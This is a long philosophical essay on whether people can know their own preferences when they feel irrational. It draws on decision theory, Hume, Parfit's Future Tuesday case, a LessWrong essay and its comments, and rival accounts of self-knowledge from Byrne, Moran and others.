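# Whether people can know their own preferences when they report feeling irrational

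## Preferences, choices and the ways they can be irrational

People often describe their own preferences as irrational. A man wants a cigarette and calls the want stupid. A woman hunting for a flat notices that she picked one flat over a second, the second over a third, and then the third over the first. Someone with two job offers still cannot say which they prefer after a week of thought. Any of these people might conclude that they do not know what they want. Whether that follows is a question for the philosophy of self-knowledge and the psychology of choice. It matters in practice wherever someone relies on what people say they prefer, as doctors do with patients and developers do when they train AI models on people's judgements.

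The smoker, the flat hunter and the job candidate have different problems, and it takes a few distinctions to see how different.

### Wants, preferences and choices

A want is a single pull towards or away from something. People have many wants at once, and these conflict. Philosophers and economists use "preference" to mean a comparison, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes as a person's subjective evaluation of one thing relative to another. An overall preference is a person's ranking of one option above another after weighing all their wants and reasons. The encyclopedia makes a similar distinction between partial preferences, which rank options in one respect such as cost or looks, and total preferences, which rank them all things considered.

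The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2024) points out in *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them* that when a choice is not straightforward, a person starts from attitudes to particular features, such as less pain or more money, and forms an overall preference between the options only towards the end of deliberation.

A choice is the act of taking one option and leaving the others. A stated preference is what a person says they prefer, and a revealed preference is what an observer infers from the person's choices. On the simplest rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, X counts as at least as good as Y for someone if they chose X from a set of options that included Y.

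All five can differ in one person at a single lunch. A woman at a canteen counter smells the chips and wants them. After weighing taste, her health and the afternoon's work, she ranks the lentil soup first, which is her overall preference. When a colleague on a diet asks what she fancies, she says the salad, out of tact. She then takes goulash, believing it is the soup, because someone in the kitchen has swapped the labels on the pots. The caterer sees from a year of her card payments that she buys pasta on most days, and infers that she prefers it. In fact she tends to come late, when only pasta is left, and the caterer has assumed that she was choosing from the whole menu.

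Some economists would object that the woman's preferences are nothing more than the caterer's ranking, once he corrects it for what was on offer. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. If he was right, the woman has no special authority about her own preferences, since anyone with her records could work them out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not followed him. Two arguments against him seem strong. Choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, as the goulash example shows. And people have preferences between outcomes they can never choose between, such as winning one lottery prize or another. The dispute also affects how to treat what people say. A stated preference can count as more behaviour, like buying pasta, or as a report by someone with access to their own mind, and it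 can express self-knowledge only if it is a report.

### Completeness, transitivity and three flats

Decision theorists usually require a rational person's preferences to meet two conditions. The notation A ≽ B means that the person considers A at least as good as B.

- Completeness: for any two options, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. If both hold, the person is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

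If a person's preferences meet both conditions and the number of options is finite, the person could rank all the options from best to worst, with ties where needed.

The job candidate's preferences seem to be incomplete. The candidate is probably not indifferent, because a small bonus would settle the choice for an indifferent person, and it often would not for people torn between careers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of gap in a ranking. There may be exactly one way to fill the gap, because the person already has a complete ranking that reflection or observation would reveal. There may be several ways to fill it, with nothing yet to determine which. Or the gap may be permanent, because the person cannot compare the options' merits on a common scale. The encyclopedia's example is a choice between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction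 of the giant panda. All three kinds could feel the same to the candidate, but the candidate can be ignorant of their own preference only in the first case, where the ranking already exists. Some researchers think that people generally construct their overall preferences when someone asks for them. Gaps are also often harmless, since someone who knows which of five things they like best has no need to rank the other four.

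The flat hunter's trouble is with transitivity. Suppose she is looking at these:

| | Monthly rent | Commute | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | £900 | 45 minutes | 50 m² |
| Flat B | £1,000 | 25 minutes | 40 m² |
| Flat C | £1,100 | 35 minutes | 60 m² |

She views them in pairs and each time chooses the flat that does better on two of the three features. Between A and B she chooses A, which is cheaper and larger. Between B and C she chooses B, which is cheaper and closer to work. Between C and A she chooses C, which is closer and larger. Each choice is defensible on its own, but no ranking fits all three, because whichever flat she puts first, she would choose another over it.

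She knows at least some of what she cares about. She wants low rent, a short commute and space, and she can rank the flats on each. Her preferences become disordered when she combines these rankings, because a person can rank options consistently on every aspect and still end up with overall preferences that run in a circle. There may be no general way to prevent this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1986 result by Steedman and Krause that no rule for turning partial rankings into an overall one can satisfy four plausible-looking conditions and also always produce a complete and transitive ranking.

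The best-known argument that this is a failure of rationality is the money pump. Suppose the flat hunter has moved into A. She prefers C, so she pays an agent £10 to switch. She prefers B to C, so she pays another £10. She prefers A to B, so she pays a third time and is back in A with £30 less. The argument assumes that she would always pay some sum, however small, for the next switch, regardless of the switches she has already made. A real tenant would presumably notice what the agent was doing. Chrisoula Andreou, whose book Thoma discusses, accepts that a rational person does not let herself end up £30 down, but denies that she must therefore give up her circular preferences. On Andreou's view, she must instead sometimes refuse a swap that she would prefer.

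Thoma shows that a rule stated purely in terms of preferences can do this. An option is "covered" if the person strictly prefers some rival both to it and to everything it beats. The rule forbids ending up with a covered option. Flat A minus £30 is covered by flat A, so the rule excludes it. None of the three flats is covered at its original price, so the flat hunter may end up with any of them. It therefore remains disputed whether circular preferences are irrational in themselves or only a hazard to be managed.

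Donald Davidson made a more radical claim for transitivity. He compared "prefers" with "longer than". If lengths could run in a circle, it would be unclear what measuring them meant, and likewise someone whose rankings run in a circle may not have preferences in the full sense. This bears on whether the flat hunter has an overall preference among A, B and C, but it does little to show that she has no other preferences, since she would presumably take any of the three over a damp cellar at twice the rent.

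### Four charges of irrationality

When people call a want or a choice irrational they can have quite different faults in mind.

One way a preference can be irrational is by resting on a false belief. David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), thought that a passion (his word for both wants and emotions) could be unreasonable only when it rested on a false judgement, either that something exists when it does not or that an action will achieve an end when it will not. In his example, he might long for a fruit because he believes it is delicious, and the longing stops once someone convinces him that he is mistaken. Even then, he added, strictly only the judgement is unreasonable.

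The smoker may not have made any such mistake. Readers argued over this case in the comments on *You are not too irrational to know your preferences*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong. One argued that the craving includes a prediction that smoking this cigarette will be a good thing to do, which contradicts everything the smoker knows. Another replied that the prediction is often correct but short-sighted, because he will feel better if he smokes now and regret it later. The reply seems right for many smokers, who understand both the immediate and the long-term effects of smoking. If such a smoker still calls his desire stupid, he must mean something else by the word.

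A smoker who says he feels irrational may mean that he is about to light a cigarette while judging that it would be better not to. Philosophers use the term akrasia for acting against one's own judgement of what is best. The fault is in the action, since he would not be akratic if he had the same craving and resisted it.

Incoherence among choices is different again, because it belongs to the whole pattern and no single choice need be the mistake. The flat hunter could break her circle by revising any one of the three. An observer can also see incoherence where there is none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dinner guest, Erna, who declines an apple when it is the last piece of fruit in the basket but takes it when there is also an orange. Her two decisions conflict if they are recorded only as choices about fruit, but they are consistent once the record includes her wish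 not to take the last piece.

Finally, someone may criticise a want for its content alone, even when the person has their facts straight, acts as they judge best and chooses consistently. Hume rejected such criticism, writing that it was not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger, or to prefer what he himself acknowledged to be his lesser good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some who disagree hold that preferences are a kind of belief, and so open to the same criticism. Hume's defenders answer that a belief is supposed to fit the world, whereas a desire is directed at making the world fit it. Others appeal to second-order preferences, which are preferences about one's preferences. An addict may prefer not to prefer smoking, and on this proposal that makes the preference for smoking open to criticism. Because the standard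 comes from the addict's own attitudes, this charge is easier to defend than a complaint about content alone, but it does not apply to a smoker who is happy to smoke.

None of these charges clearly applies to the job candidate. Being unable to rank two jobs doesn't involve a false belief, a lapse of will or a contradiction. It is irrational only on the view that a rational person must be able to rank everything.

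### Does it exist, is it known, should it be acted on?

People easily confuse whether someone has a preference, whether they know they have it, and whether they should act on it. The smoker who says "I can't really want this, it's killing me" is treating a reason not to smoke as evidence that he doesn't want to. He plainly wants the cigarette and knows that he does, but whether he should smoke it is in doubt.

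Acting on an overall preference can be a mistake in the same way. Thoma argues that a preference can misrepresent what a person cares about, and so be mistaken by that person's own standards. Suppose the flat hunter came to prefer a flat that was more expensive, further out and smaller than another, and had no other advantages. She would have this preference and might report it accurately, but she would still do better not to act on it.

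A person can also have a preference that is a good guide to action without knowing it. If the undecided job candidate does prefer one offer, a friend who has listened to them talk about both might notice first, and taking that job would satisfy the preference whether or not the candidate knew about it.

If the candidate has no preference, they cannot know that they prefer the hospital job, because they don't. They can still know that they have no preference, and that they want the higher pay at one job and the better colleagues at the other. They may also have excellent reason to pick one by Friday, when both offers lapse.

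The question about action also involves standards that may not match anything in the person's present mind. Philosophers in one ethical tradition judge a person's welfare by the preferences they would have after thorough, calm deliberation, with full information and no errors of reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there seems to be no easy way to work out what those preferences would be. Someone can know their actual preferences while knowing nothing about their idealised ones.

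### What knowing a preference takes

A person knows that they prefer A to B if they judge that they do and are right by more than luck. Philosophers call this kind of judgement a self-ascription. If the job candidate tosses a coin, announces "I prefer the hospital" and happens to be correct, the self-ascription is true but isn't knowledge, because the coin would have landed the same way whatever they preferred.

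This is a modest standard. Among the strongest claims philosophers have made for self-knowledge is that it is infallible, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* defines as being unable to believe falsely that one is in a given mental state. Knowing a preference does not require infallibility, just as people can know where they left their keys even though they are sometimes wrong about it. The encyclopedia reports that most philosophers think self-knowledge is especially secure and that people sometimes gain it by a method only they can use, though a minority deny that it is special at all. Even if the minority is right, people could know their preferences in the way they know other things. Listeners usually defer to what a person says about their own mind, but this does not settle whether the person knows it. *Introduction: self-knowledge in perspective* separates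 this deference, known as first-person authority, from the claim that a person's beliefs about their own mind are more likely to amount to knowledge.

People can know what they prefer without being able to explain why. Thoma remarks that saying somebody chose an option because she preferred it tells a listener almost nothing, since the listener wants to know which feature of the option decided the choice. The person choosing may not know this herself. Someone looking for a flat may be sure she prefers one to another well before she works out that the commute decided it.

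## The argument that being irrational does not stop people knowing what they want

*You are not too irrational to know your preferences*, the essay whose readers argued about the smoker, directly addresses the worry about self-knowledge. Damon Pourtahmaseb-Sasi, a licensed marriage and family therapist who usually goes by Damon Sasi, published it in November 2024 under the pen name Daystar Eld. He had worked as a therapist for 13 years, five of them with clients from the rationalist and effective altruist communities. Rationalists gather around sites such as LessWrong to improve their reasoning, and effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Calling someone "irrational" is a serious criticism in these communities. Sasi had seen partners, friends and, most often, parents call people "irrational" or "stupid" to shame them out of what they wanted.

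His evidence is clinical experience. He calls the essay a very short, colloquial version of points that could fill a book, but says he is extremely confident of the main ones.

### Ice cream and dishes

In an example Sasi gives, Ash and Bryce are on their way home from dinner when Ash sees an ice cream shop and wants to stop, because the ice cream will be tasty. Bryce replies that it is only an exaggerated dose of the sugar and dairy that humans evolved to enjoy. Bryce adds that it might make Ash fatter, less attractive and poorer, and shorten Ash's life, and that the money would do more good if spent on malaria nets. Ash accepts all this and still wants the ice cream. Bryce calls that stupid. Sasi expects most readers to see that something has gone wrong in this conversation, but thinks many would have started to doubt themselves if Bryce had said "irrational".

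His other main example concerns housework. Someone wants a partner who helps around the house, even though the partner earns five times as much and the partner's time is supposedly worth more. Sasi says that this has nothing to do with rationality. He says the same of wishing that the partner would sometimes do the dishes to show that they value the other person's time. But if the person refuses every other solution and insists that a partner who won't do the dishes doesn't love them, their rationality can be assessed, because the belief about love may be false and the ultimatum may wreck a relationship they want to keep. Sasi also imagines someone who tries other arrangements, listens to the arguments and decides that they don't want to be with a person who never helps with the dishes, however good the relationship is otherwise. Many people would find this odd, but he does not think it irrational.

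Sasi defines rationality as a way of forming beliefs that minimises false ones, together with a course of action that best fulfils one's goals. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Wants are feelings. They do not assert anything that could be true or false.
2. Rationality is a standard for beliefs and actions.
3. So no want is irrational in itself.
4. People know what they feel.
5. So people know what they want, however irrational they may be in other ways.

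### Which steps follow

Step 3 follows from the first two, but step 2 depends heavily on the definition of irrationality, which mentions beliefs and actions but not wants. Anyone who defines irrationality more broadly can reject step 2. One commenter, an economist, agreed with Sasi that preferences are neither rational nor irrational, but expected colleagues to answer that they define irrationality to include preferences that are inconsistent over time.

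Step 5, that people know what they want, depends on steps 1 and 4, that wants are feelings and that people know their feelings. It doesn't depend on step 3, that wants are neither rational nor irrational, so it could be true even if some wants are irrational. Proving step 3 would not show that people know their wants. A person's blood pressure is also neither rational nor irrational, and most people could not say what theirs is without measuring it.

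Sasi makes an exception to step 4. He writes that nobody is too stupid or irrational to know what they feel, but that people can be too "disembodied or disassociated" to know, and that there are many such cases. In a footnote he adds that some people have trouble feeling their wants as physical sensations, that feelings are often hard to put into words, and that people sometimes say they want things they only think they should want.

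This exception may include some people who feel irrational. Suppose a trainee solicitor says she wants to become a partner in her firm and finds it senseless that she dreads going to work. She may have two conflicting wants and know both. Or she may only think she ought to want the partnership, because her parents would be proud, and mistake that for wanting it. Her dread would then seem senseless because of this mistake. Her sense of being irrational would be a clue that she doesn't know what she wants, even though irrationality isn't what keeps her from knowing.

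The argument also slides from wants to overall preferences. Sasi uses "want" and "preference" more or less interchangeably, and applies the argument to careers and to the choice between monogamy and open relationships as readily as to ice cream. Step 1 is plausible for a craving but much less plausible for an overall preference.

The essay's own dialogue shows the difference. Bryce later asks whether Ash would take something equally tasty but healthier, and Ash says maybe, but right now just wants the ice cream. Ash is certain about wanting ice cream but unsure how it ranks against the healthier option. Similarly, the person who decides against a partner who never does the dishes has compared whole relationships, and it seems unlikely that they got the answer from any single feeling.

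On Sasi's account, people use reason only when they decide what to do about their wants. But this is also when they form many of their overall preferences, using the kind of thinking that he agrees can go wrong. People may still know perfectly well what these preferences are, even if they reasoned badly in forming them. But because the preferences come from this kind of thinking, step 4 cannot explain how people know them, and the claim that they do needs some other support.

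The same gap affects what Sasi says about inconsistency. He thinks talk of "inconsistent preferences" makes sense only if one thinks of a person as a single entity or expects all of a person's parts to agree all the time. This is a fair reply about wants, since Ash can want both ice cream and a longer life without being confused, but it does not help the flat hunter, whose trouble is with her overall preferences.

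### When to listen to a critic

Sasi also offers a test for anyone who is told they are being irrational. The critic should first show that they understand the person's goals, and then that they know something the person doesn't about whether the person's actions will achieve those goals. Bryce fails both parts. He assumes that health and money matter more to Ash than they do at that moment, and Ash already knows everything Bryce says. A friend would pass if they knew about Ash's nut allergy and had read on the door that the shop puts nuts in everything.

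A commenter asked what to say to a 13-year-old who has stopped doing schoolwork because they don't like it. Sasi said he would accept the dislike, ask what the child thinks school and homework are for, and tell truthful stories about how leaving education has gone for different people, including some who did well. This follows the test closely because it starts with the child's goals and then adds information.

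The test seems too strict in one respect. A friend can reasonably point out that the flat hunter's choices run in a circle, even though she could have worked that out from her own answers. Another commenter worried that it could be a mistake to ignore advisers whose recommendations keep turning out well but who explain them badly. The commenter conceded, though, that people who trust advice they don't understand are open to exploitation.

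The test is about whether a criticism deserves attention, and a critic can pass it without showing that the person doesn't know what they want. Ash could hear about the nuts, walk on, and still know that the ice cream looked good.

### Hume and the man who ignores Tuesdays

The idea that wants are not open to rational criticism is much older than the essay. Hume thought that passion and reason could not be at war. *Of the influencing motives of the will*, the section of his *Treatise* that contains the remark about the scratched finger, begins with the opposing common view that they are at war and that people are virtuous so far as they side with reason. Mattey, in a commentary with the same title, traces this view back at least to Plato's *Republic* and names the Stoics as its most prominent champions.

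Hume argued that a belief represents something, and is false when it represents it wrongly, whereas a passion doesn't represent anything. When he is angry, he says, his anger no more refers to another object than his thirst or his height does. A passion therefore cannot be false, and so cannot contradict reason. Sasi gets from step 1 to step 3 in much the same way. Both also connect wants to pain and pleasure. Hume, in *Of liberty and necessity*, counts desire and aversion among the passions that arise immediately from pain or pleasure, and Sasi calls wants complex forms of predicted pain and pleasure.

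One of Sasi's commenters raised a difficulty for both of them. A person can feel happy without being happy about anything in particular, but a desire is always for something. If this is right, knowing a want takes more than noticing a feeling, because the person also has to be right about what the want is for. For example, someone who feels restless and goes to the fridge may in fact be tired.

Hume would probably not have accepted step 4 as a full account of how people know their wants. He thought that some desires, such as the love of life and kindness to children, are so calm that people know them more by their effects than by how they feel. A father at work wants his daughter to be safe even when he isn't thinking about her. He surely knows that he wants this, but he doesn't learn it by noticing a feeling. Philosophers have several rival accounts of how people know such desires.

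The British philosopher Derek Parfit rejected step 3. Chappell, in *Parfit's Ethics*, describes objectivity in ethics and practical rationality as one of Parfit's central concerns. Parfit opposed subjectivism, the view that a person's reasons for acting ultimately depend on what that person wants. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a man who cares greatly, and equally, about his pleasures and pains on every future day except Tuesdays, when he doesn't care what will happen to him. When a Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anyone. But when he plans ahead, he would rather have agony on a Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day.

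The man has no strange beliefs about Tuesdays. He accepts that the pain will be just as bad and that he will be the one to suffer it, so a follower of Hume can't trace the fault to a false judgement. Yet he chooses agony over a slight ache only because the agony will fall on a Tuesday. In an interview, Parfit (1995) compared him to people who put off an ordeal even though they know the delay will make it worse. Parfit argued that the extra pain is a reason not to postpone the ordeal, and that the delay itself is no reason to postpone it, because it will not make the ordeal hurt less when it comes.

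Some philosophers dispute the verdict. Sharon Street wrote a paper defending the man's attitude, and *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post replying to her, describes one of her readings of the case. On this reading, the man's preferences change at midnight, and he spends Tuesday regretting the agonising operation he booked. If so, his Monday preference is less clearly irrational by itself, because much of what seems wrong may lie in its conflict with his preference on Tuesday.

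Whether the man can know his own preference does not depend on who is right. Suppose that on Monday a clinic offers him an operation without anaesthetic on Tuesday, or the same operation with anaesthetic and a slight ache on Wednesday. He asks for Tuesday. The receptionist asks whether he really prefers this, and he correctly says yes. Parfit's criticism requires the man to have the preference, and nothing in the story prevents him from knowing that he has it. He can also know on Monday that he will regret his choice within a day. He ranks one outcome above another, so the case also covers the overall preferences that Sasi's argument leaves out.

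Parfit's case is imaginary, and he stipulates what the man prefers. It shows that a preference could be both irrational and known, which refutes the view that people can't know what they want simply because what they want is irrational. The case is not evidence of how often real people who feel irrational are right about their preferences.

### Objections from the essay's readers

The first commenter on *You are not too irrational to know your preferences* thought it would help many people but doubted that it described them accurately. This reader saw no sharp line between wants and beliefs, because both change in response to experience. Someone may dislike pu-erh tea ice cream the first time and come to enjoy it after several tries. They may also warm to a flavour because the people around them admire it, or go off ice cream after a bad stomach upset. Another reader made a similar objection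 to Sasi's use of the orthogonality thesis, a claim from AI theory that an agent's intelligence and goals can vary independently. Sasi applies the thesis to people, but this reader said that human minds do not divide neatly into beliefs and values.

Sasi agreed that wants change and revised the essay to say so more clearly. He maintained that people cannot change their wants at will in the moment, and that feeling or not feeling a want now is different from always or never feeling it. This seems enough to defend the claim that people can know their present wants, just as they can read a thermometer even though the temperature changes. But people who know what they want today may not know what they will want next year, and many important choices, such as careers, depend on knowing that.

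The influence of status is more troublesome because it can work in two ways. Admiration for a flavour may make someone enjoy it, in which case they have a new want and may know that they have it, even if they would be embarrassed to learn where it came from. But it may only make them say that they enjoy it, and if they believe what they say, they are mistaken. The person may find it hard to tell which has happened.

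Other readers argued that wants contain predictions. One said the sudden pull of an ice cream shop combines a simple liking for sweet and comforting things with a prediction, which can be wrong, that this ice cream will be sweet and comforting. Another reader, who had moved between cities, said that when he craved a dish from a chain restaurant, he was usually remembering the best version he had eaten, made by a good cook at one branch. The local branch would probably serve something closer to average.

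Sasi answers that the predictions behind a want may be false, but the want itself "just is what it is", like a sensation of hunger or heat. This is correct but incomplete. The diner knows that he wants the dish, and is mistaken about whether the restaurant down the road sells what he has in mind. But people often ask themselves what they want in order to find out what would satisfy them, and a false prediction can lead them to the wrong answer. For example, someone can know that they want an ice cream but wrongly expect to enjoy it.

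One commenter suggested three things Bryce might have meant by his criticism: that Ash shouldn't act on the want, that Ash would stop enjoying ice cream if they knew everything it leads to, or that with this knowledge Ash would feel more drawn to the results of going without. Sasi agreed that people like Bryce usually mean something of this sort, though he thought they often also imply that Ash is stupid. The first possibility is about how Ash should act and the other two are about what a better-informed Ash would want, so none of them implies that Ash is wrong about wanting ice cream now.

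The commenter who said that desires are always for something also argued that they must fit together, as beliefs must. Wanting a thing to be true while wanting it to be false is irrational, on this view, just as believing both would be. The commenter added a rule from decision theory. Let P(A) be how likely a person thinks A is, and U(A) how strongly they desire that A be true. If A and B cannot both be true, then

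U(A or B) = (P(A) × U(A) + P(B) × U(B)) / (P(A) + P(B)).

Suppose Ash thinks there is a 60% chance that the shop has only vanilla left and a 20% chance that it has only sorbet, and desires these outcomes at strengths 10 and 2. Ash's desire that the shop have one or the other should then have strength (0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 2) / 0.8 = 8. A strength of 12 would make no sense, because Ash would then desire "vanilla or sorbet" more than either outcome.

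If desires must satisfy this rule, step 2 fails, at least for desires taken together. The conclusion about knowledge could still be true, since Ash might report strengths of 12, 10 and 2 accurately and learn only afterwards that they clash. But someone who gives such answers may not have had definite strengths of desire to report. Whether they did depends on how people form preferences, which can't be determined from the rule alone.

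One reader replaced the ice cream with methamphetamine and observed that Bryce now looked like a hero. Sasi accepted that the reasons against methamphetamine are far stronger and that Ash would be much more irrational to take it, but insisted that choosing to take the drug is separate from wanting it. He seems clearly right about knowledge, since a friend who begs an addict not to give in is not suggesting that the addict is mistaken about what they crave.

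The reader who had defended the smoker's craving as correct but short-sighted also questioned the smoker's wish to stop. A cigarette can bring a feeling of control, a break and some company. The wish to stop may come from real concern for health, but this reader suspected that it often comes from a sense that smoking is uncool and that anyone who defends it will be scolded.

A smoker like this may be embarrassed by his craving and sure that he wants to stop, when he only thinks he should want to. This is one of the exceptions in Sasi's footnote. The reader who had called the prediction about the craving false replied that more than 90% of smokers would value their health but weigh the downsides badly. Both this reader and the craving's defender were guessing at the numbers. Even if the defender is right, the smoker still knows that he has the craving he calls irrational, and he is mistaken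 only about wanting to stop.

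## How a person finds out what they want

Sasi's argument depends on people knowing what they feel, but he does not explain how they know it. A good test of this premise is a want that the person thinks is worthless. Suppose Omar is in bed at one in the morning and wants to play another round of a game on his phone. He thinks the game is a waste of time. He will be tired tomorrow, he is learning nothing, and he hasn't enjoyed it much lately. He says that wanting to play makes no sense, but if someone asked whether he wanted to, he would say yes at once.

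Most people would believe him. Philosophers disagree about how he could know what he wants, and on some of their theories his low opinion of the game makes this harder.

### Privileged and peculiar access

In *Knowing What I Want*, Alex Byrne distinguishes two advantages that people are usually thought to have in knowing their own minds. They have "privileged access" if their beliefs about their own mental states are more likely to amount to knowledge than their beliefs about other people's. They have "peculiar access" if they know their own mental states by a method that works only on themselves.

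In Byrne's example, an office worker called Jim believes that he wants a cup of tea and that his colleague Pam wants a coffee. Pam usually has coffee at this hour and is heading for the kitchen, but she has already had her coffee and wants a chocolate biscuit. Jim is much less likely to be wrong about his tea, and he doesn't have to watch himself walk to the kettle to find out that he wants it. Byrne thinks people are right to trust Jim about this because he then drinks the tea and looks satisfied.

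People can have peculiar access to their own minds without privileged access. For example, they seem to have their own way of telling that they are anxious or depressed, but they are not especially reliable about it. Byrne also accepts that people may be less secure about their desires than about their beliefs, and that it would be quite normal to question whether Jim really wants to run the company or stay single for ever. So Omar's method need only be reasonably reliable, but it has to work on a want he disapproves of.

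### Looking at the world to learn about the mind

Gareth Evans influentially suggested in 1982 that people answer questions about their beliefs by thinking about the world. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the same things as if they had asked whether there will be one, such as armies and treaties. You don't search your mind for a belief. Philosophers call this transparency, because people look through their own minds to the world. Conlan, Merlo and Wright (2020), in *Eyes Directed Outwards*, point out that Evans seems to say people must answer this way. It is more plausible that people can answer this way, since someone could also reply that they have never thought about it.

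Byrne turns the suggestion into a rule: "If p, believe that you believe that p." People who apply the rule to themselves get the right answer, because they can't start from p without believing it. This is true even if p is false. If Jim thinks it is raining because Pam came in with a wet umbrella, he is right that he believes it, even if the rain stopped an hour ago. Still, the rule looks like terrible reasoning, since the fact that there is a coin in your pocket is no sign that Pam believes there is. Conlan and colleagues doubt that getting the right answer this way is enough for knowledge. Someone who infers a conclusion from a premise that barely supports it seems irrational, even if the conclusion is bound to be true.

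Wants need a different question, since Omar can't find out whether he wants to play by checking whether he is playing. In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Richard Moran proposed that people ask whether the thing is worth wanting. Krista Lawlor, in *Knowing What One Wants* (2009), illustrates his view with fear. A rational person who wonders whether they fear unemployment considers whether it is something to be feared, and if they decide that it is, they come to fear it. Moran thought that people can have wants they didn't reason their way to, but that they must see reasons for a want to know it in the ordinary first-person way.

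Omar sees no reasons for playing that he would endorse. Moran allows that Omar could still want to play and know it, but only in the way he might learn from a therapist that he wants revenge on his brother. He would be estranged from the desire. So on this theory, irrationality damages self-knowledge because it leaves Omar with an outsider's knowledge of his own mind.

Moran made an exception for bodily desires such as hunger. Jonathan Webber (2016), in *Knowing One's Own Desires*, rejects the division between bodily desires and desires that respond to judgement, pointing out that many wants survive a contrary judgement without being rooted in bodily needs. Someone may decide that it would be good to cycle to work and still want to drive, or judge that a day of old films would be a waste and want it anyway. Moran later conceded that a person can want something because it is trivial and disgusting,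 and can acknowledge this want as their own. According to Webber, Moran did not clearly explain how the person would know they had it.

Moran's method would give Omar the right answer if he asked whether playing is attractive to him instead of whether it is good. But Webber argues that how attractive something is to a person depends on what they already want, so Omar would have to know some of his wants before he could answer. Moran's method would then depend on another way of knowing one's wants.

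Lawlor's simpler objection is that Moran confuses the question of what to want with the question of what one does want. A person can set aside whether something is feasible, or good for their family, and still ask whether they want it. This seems right. Omar has already decided that the game is not worth wanting, and it would be odd to tell him that this settles whether he wants it.

### Byrne's rule for wants

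Byrne also directs Omar's attention to the game, but does not require Omar to endorse the want. Byrne imagines a companion asking him whether he wants to go to a sushi bar across town or an Indian restaurant across the street. He thinks about the food, the décor and the journey, decides the Indian restaurant is best, and says he wants to go there. This suggests the rule "If φing is the best option, believe that you want to φ", where φ stands for any action.

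But the rule misses some wants, since he may also want to go to the sushi bar even though it comes second. It also produces false ones. Suppose he dislikes both cuisines and finds his companion tedious, but the companion will refuse to publish his poetry if he cancels. Going to the Indian restaurant is then his best option, and he doesn't want to do it. Byrne therefore replaces "best" with "desirable":

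"If φing is a desirable option, believe that you want to φ."

By "desirable" he means having the qualities that make people want a thing, such as being pleasant or excellent. If it meant "desired", the rule would be useless. When he considers joining a discussion in the department lounge, he wonders whether he will impress people or embarrass himself, not whether he wants to join in.

The rule does not guarantee a true answer. Byrne describes lying miserably on a sofa, knowing that a bike ride by the river would cheer him up, and not wanting to go. But he thinks people mostly want the options they believe to be desirable, so someone who follows the rule will mostly be right. This holds even when they are mistaken about an option's merits, because their wants match their beliefs about it. The rule works only for finding out one's own wants. Walking to work tomorrow would be a desirable option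 for Pam, since she would avoid a traffic jam and earn a promotion, but she doesn't know this and wants to drive. The rule would therefore explain both privileged and peculiar access. Byrne admits that a reliable rule does not automatically give people knowledge, but he thinks it is up to his critics to show why this one doesn't.

Byrne also argues that people probably learn about all their mental states in broadly the same way. If they used one mechanism for beliefs and another for everything else, some people would presumably lose one and keep the other. Someone who lost the second would still know what she believed, but would have to infer that her shin itched from noticing herself scratching it. Byrne says that such cases never seem to occur. Milder ones may, though, since the people Sasi mentions who have trouble feeling their wants presumably know their beliefs as well as anyone.

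Byrne does not think people follow the rule blindly. In his sofa example, he doesn't conclude that he wants to cycle, because he knows that he intends to stay there, that he can't do both, and that staying is neither desirable nor better overall. If he wanted to cycle, he would have no reason to stay.

This exception does not help Omar, who wants something he thinks undesirable. Byrne has a companion rule for undesirable options: "If φing is an undesirable option, believe that you do not want to φ." If Omar followed it, he would wrongly conclude that he doesn't want to play.

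### When people want what they don't value

Lauren Ashwell argues in *Knowing Our Desires* that every theory on which people learn what they want from their value judgements has trouble with cases where the two differ. People can judge exercise valuable and know that they don't want to do it. They can also know that they want another drink without judging it valuable.

Byrne could reply that the drink is desirable in a weak sense. According to Ashwell, Byrne thinks people can find a cup of tea or singing in the shower valuable just because there is something good about it. There is presumably something good about Omar's game too, since it is at least absorbing. But Ashwell objects that far too many things are desirable in this sense. Burning precious family photographs would keep her warm on a cold night, and she knows she has no desire to do it.

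Byrne could exclude the photographs by insisting, as he does with the sushi bar, that an option must be desirable outright and not only in some respect. But Omar would say the game isn't desirable outright either. It is hard to find a sense of "desirable" that includes the game and excludes the photographs, other than "attractive to me", which brings back the problem Webber raised for Moran. In a later book, Byrne says the relevant sense is easy to miss. Conlan and colleagues reply that nobody finds the question "Do I want this?" hard to understand, so it would be strange if people answered it by answering a question that is easy to misunderstand.

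Michael Roche (2023), in *Introspection, transparency, and desire*, defends the rule that people can find out what they want by asking what is desirable. He thinks cases where the two differ seem important because they are intriguing, but that they may be fairly rare. People usually want what they judge desirable, such as good health for their children or a competent mechanic, because the same interests shape both the want and the judgement. For the hard cases, he imagines Sinclair, who has decided that he urgently needs to quit smoking but keeps checking his watch before his break and glancing at a colleague's bag, where he knows there are cigarettes. Roche suggests that Sinclair may have an urge for nicotine but no desire for a cigarette. If that distinction fails, Roche's second explanation is that Sinclair infers his desire from evidence about himself instead of using the rule.

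The second explanation is more convincing, but it means that the rule no longer explains how people know the wants they disapprove of, which are the wants that make them feel irrational. *Predictably Irrational?*, a chapter by Quassim Cassam, adopts the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's definition, which says that an attitude is irrational in the clearest sense when it fails to conform to the person's own judgement. An example is being afraid of a spider in the bath while knowing there is no reason to be. Hunger cannot be irrational in this sense, even straight after a big meal, because it is not the sort of thing people have for reasons. If Omar's want is irrational in this sense, then by definition it has not followed his judgement, so his judgement is a poor guide to whether he has it.

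People's reports of feeling irrational also suggest that they can detect a want without relying on their opinion of it. If Omar could learn about his wants only by judging what was worth wanting, he would decide that the game was worthless, conclude that he didn't want to play, and be puzzled to find himself playing. He would never notice a conflict between what he wanted and what he thought worth wanting, so he couldn't say "I want this and it makes no sense". He might sometimes be wrong about what he wants, but people say this sort of thing so often that a theory of self-knowledge should explain how they can.

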